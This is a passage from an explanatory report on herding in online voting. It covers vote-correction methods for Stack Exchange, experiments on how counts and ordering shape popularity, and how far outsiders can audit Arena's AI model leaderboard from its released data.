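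Even then, the voters, their questions or the website may have changed. Chen and colleagues could check for this because their data included the time of each vote, the language and difficulty of the prompt, and an anonymised voter identifier. The identifiers come from network addresses, so one may cover several people. Among identifiers seen for at least a month, the share of votes rejecting both answers still rose by 1.90 percentage points a month, so new voters with higher standards couldn't explain the whole trend.

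They also corrected for changes that affect the whole site. For each of 18 models with many votes, they subtracted the monthly shift in verdicts on other unchanged models. This reduced the average monthly rise in votes rejecting both answers from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points. A herding study could use unchanged models in the same way, as long as their rankings hadn't changed either.

### Correcting votes after people cast them

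On a site with visible counts, researchers can try to estimate how people would have voted under equal conditions. Liu and colleagues developed a method for this, called counterfactual voting adjustment, for Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Users there vote answers up or down, and by default the answers with the most up-votes minus down-votes appear first. An early up-vote therefore improves both an answer's visible score and its position.

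In their model, the chance that the next vote on an answer is an up-vote is

chance of an up-vote = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), with x = q + λR + νL + β / (1 + D)

Here *q* is the answer's quality, *R* is the share of up-votes among its votes so far, *L* is its length compared with the other answers, and *D* is its position, with 1 at the top. λ, ν and β set how strongly the vote record, length and position affect voters, so λ measures herding. The position term falls from β/2 for the top answer to β/5 for the fourth.

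In this invented example, λ and β are both 1 and the answers are equally long:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (*q*) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| What voters saw | Top position, 90% up-votes | Fourth position, 60% up-votes |
| Chance of an up-vote | 83% | 79% |
| Chance if both were at the top with 50% up-votes | 77% | 82% |

Answer B is better, but A gets a larger share of up-votes because voters see it under more favourable conditions. The method first finds the values of *q*, λ, ν and β that best explain the actual votes. It then predicts how people would have voted if they had seen every answer under the same conditions. It averages these predictions over the positions and records that occur across the whole site, whereas the table uses only one position and one record.

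In effect, a vote counts for more if the conditions made it less likely. Liu and colleagues gave an example in which two answers each got three up-votes, one always in first position and the other always in second. The method gave the answer in second position a higher quality estimate (0.486 compared with 0.466). In another example, two answers each got three up-votes and three down-votes. The first got all its up-votes before its down-votes, while the second's up-votes and down-votes alternated. The first answer's estimate was lower (−0.146 compared with −0.118) because its down-votes went against a favourable record.

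A final count of three upvotes and three downvotes doesn't show the order in which they were cast. The method needs that order, and it also has to reconstruct the record and position that each voter saw. Stack Exchange publishes enough data to do this.

Liu and colleagues then compared their ranking of answers with the site's usual order and with an earlier correction, the Chinese Voting Process. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation. These are the results for the politics community:

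| Standard of quality | Up-votes minus down-votes | Earlier correction | New correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known quality, simulated votes | 0.378 | 0.483 | 0.488 |
| Tone of users' comments | 0.025 | 0.147 | 0.175 |
| Helpfulness as judged by GPT-4o | 0.082 | 0.214 | 0.257 |

A correlation of 0.257 means the ranking puts about 63% of pairs of answers in the same order as GPT-4o does, compared with 54% for the site's usual order. The new correction had a higher correlation than both alternatives in about three-quarters of the 120 communities. But in a forum where users discuss the rules of Code Golf, a programming game, the usual order agreed better with both the comments and GPT-4o.

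The simulation is an easy test because the researchers used the same model to generate the votes and to correct them. The other two standards aren't independent of each other or of the votes. GPT-4o rated the tone of the comments and also read them before judging helpfulness. Commenters could see the vote counts, so herding may have affected their comments too. The correction model also leaves out influences such as the author's reputation, which could affect both the earlier votes and the next one.

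The method can't be applied directly to Arena, where the two answers in a battle have no earlier record or position on a list. Researchers could instead use each model's published rank at the time of the vote, but they would need dated votes on unchanged models whose rank moved. Arena's correction terms don't adjust for a model's published rank.

### Designs for sites with visible counts

A site can also try to prevent herding. Abeliuk and colleagues compared four designs in the experiment with science stories. Their 1,621 participants each read one of ten stories and decided whether to recommend it. The researchers measured a story's quality by the share of its readers who recommended it.

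| Order of stories | Recommendations shown | Average share of the leading story | Inequality (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By popularity | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| By estimated quality | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| By estimated quality | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | No | 19% | 0.35 |

**Hiding counts until people vote** is simple. When stories were sorted by quality, hiding the recommendations reduced the leader's share from 35% to 27%. The researchers found no significant change in predictability, but they had too few worlds to detect a small one. Visitors lose information that could help them choose, and some may vote carelessly just to see the result. Hiding the counts also achieves less if the list is still sorted by popularity. *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (2014) points out that showing counts on such a list uses social influence twice, through the counts and through the order.

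**Delaying the display of counts** lets a site collect independent choices before visitors can see how others voted. No randomized experiment appears to have compared immediate and delayed counts, but the Pólya urn shows why a delay could help. If the first 100 people choose independently between two equally good options and the urn process begins only then, the first option's share will end between about 36% and 64% in 95 cases out of 100. Without the delay, it could end anywhere from 0 to 100%. However, early visitors get no guidance, and an unpopular product could wait months for its hundredth choice.

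**Randomising the order** gives every item an equal chance of a good position. In the experiment, the top position received about 30% of clicks even when the order was random, three times what it would have received if clicks were spread evenly. But people then have to search for what they want, which would be impractical on a site with millions of models, such as Hugging Face. A leaderboard could randomise only the order of models whose scores are too close to separate. This would also show whether first place brings a model more clicks, since each visitor would see the tied models in a random order.

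Ranking by estimated quality made the outcome significantly more predictable than ranking by popularity, even with recommendations visible. A different story finished first in each of the four worlds ordered by popularity. In the four worlds ordered by quality with recommendations visible, one of two stories of similar quality always finished first.

Estimating quality takes a lot of data. Abeliuk and colleagues pooled the results from all 16 worlds, giving them about 160 readers per story, compared with only about ten in a single world. With ten readers, the standard error of a story's recommendation rate is about 16 percentage points, while the stories' actual rates ranged from roughly 35% to 50%. A real site has only one world, so it would need many more visitors to estimate quality as accurately.

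*On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) predicts that when products are ordered by quality and popularity counts are visible, the best product eventually takes the whole market. *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* finds that a related ordering, based also on appeal and current popularity, makes outcomes mostly predictable, except between songs that are almost equally attractive. The leading AI models may be that closely matched.

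### What can outsiders check today?

In 2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised that from July 1 the company would share all the votes behind its public leaderboard so that others could reproduce it. In the April 2026 policy, however, Arena says that it releases "a fraction of the data", though it still says that anyone can audit the leaderboard. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, has the same wording.

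Arena's main releases are useful for different purposes:

| Release | Contents | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Vote log, August 2024 | 1.8 million votes with times and anonymised voter identifiers | No prompts or answers |
| Conversations, July 2025 | 140,000 votes with full conversations | No times or voter identifiers among the main fields |
| Arena-Rank, December 2025 | The code that calculates the scores | No complete set of current votes |
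| Leaderboard history, April 2026 | Published rankings since May 2023, with dates | No individual votes |

LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) combined conversations with times and anonymised voter identifiers, but covered only about 33,000 votes.

The July 2025 release is small compared with the more than 5 million votes Arena mentioned in February 2026. Arena's research announcements between November 2025 and November 2026 include the ranking code and leaderboard history, but no complete set of votes. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce today's leaderboard from what Arena has announced.

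Outsiders can use the ranking code to check how Arena turns a given set of votes into scores. But LMArena separated this code from the software that prepares the data, so they can't use it to check whether Arena was right to discard a particular vote. They have to rely on descriptions in the Arena changelog, such as its September 2025 notice about removing voters with statistically unusual patterns.

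The July 2025 conversations can be used to test how one vote affects the next within a conversation. LMArena found that Gemini models did better in later rounds if the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model. A Gemini win could therefore make another Gemini win more likely, even if the voter ignored the models' names. Results for OpenAI's models were mixed.

Outsiders could also combine the August 2024 votes with the leaderboard history that Arena released in 2026. They could then see which ranking was public when each person voted and check whether unchanged models won more often after moving up. Nobody appears to have published this analysis. Repeating it for today's models would require newer votes with dates and anonymised voter identifiers. Arena could release these without the conversation text, as it did in 2024.
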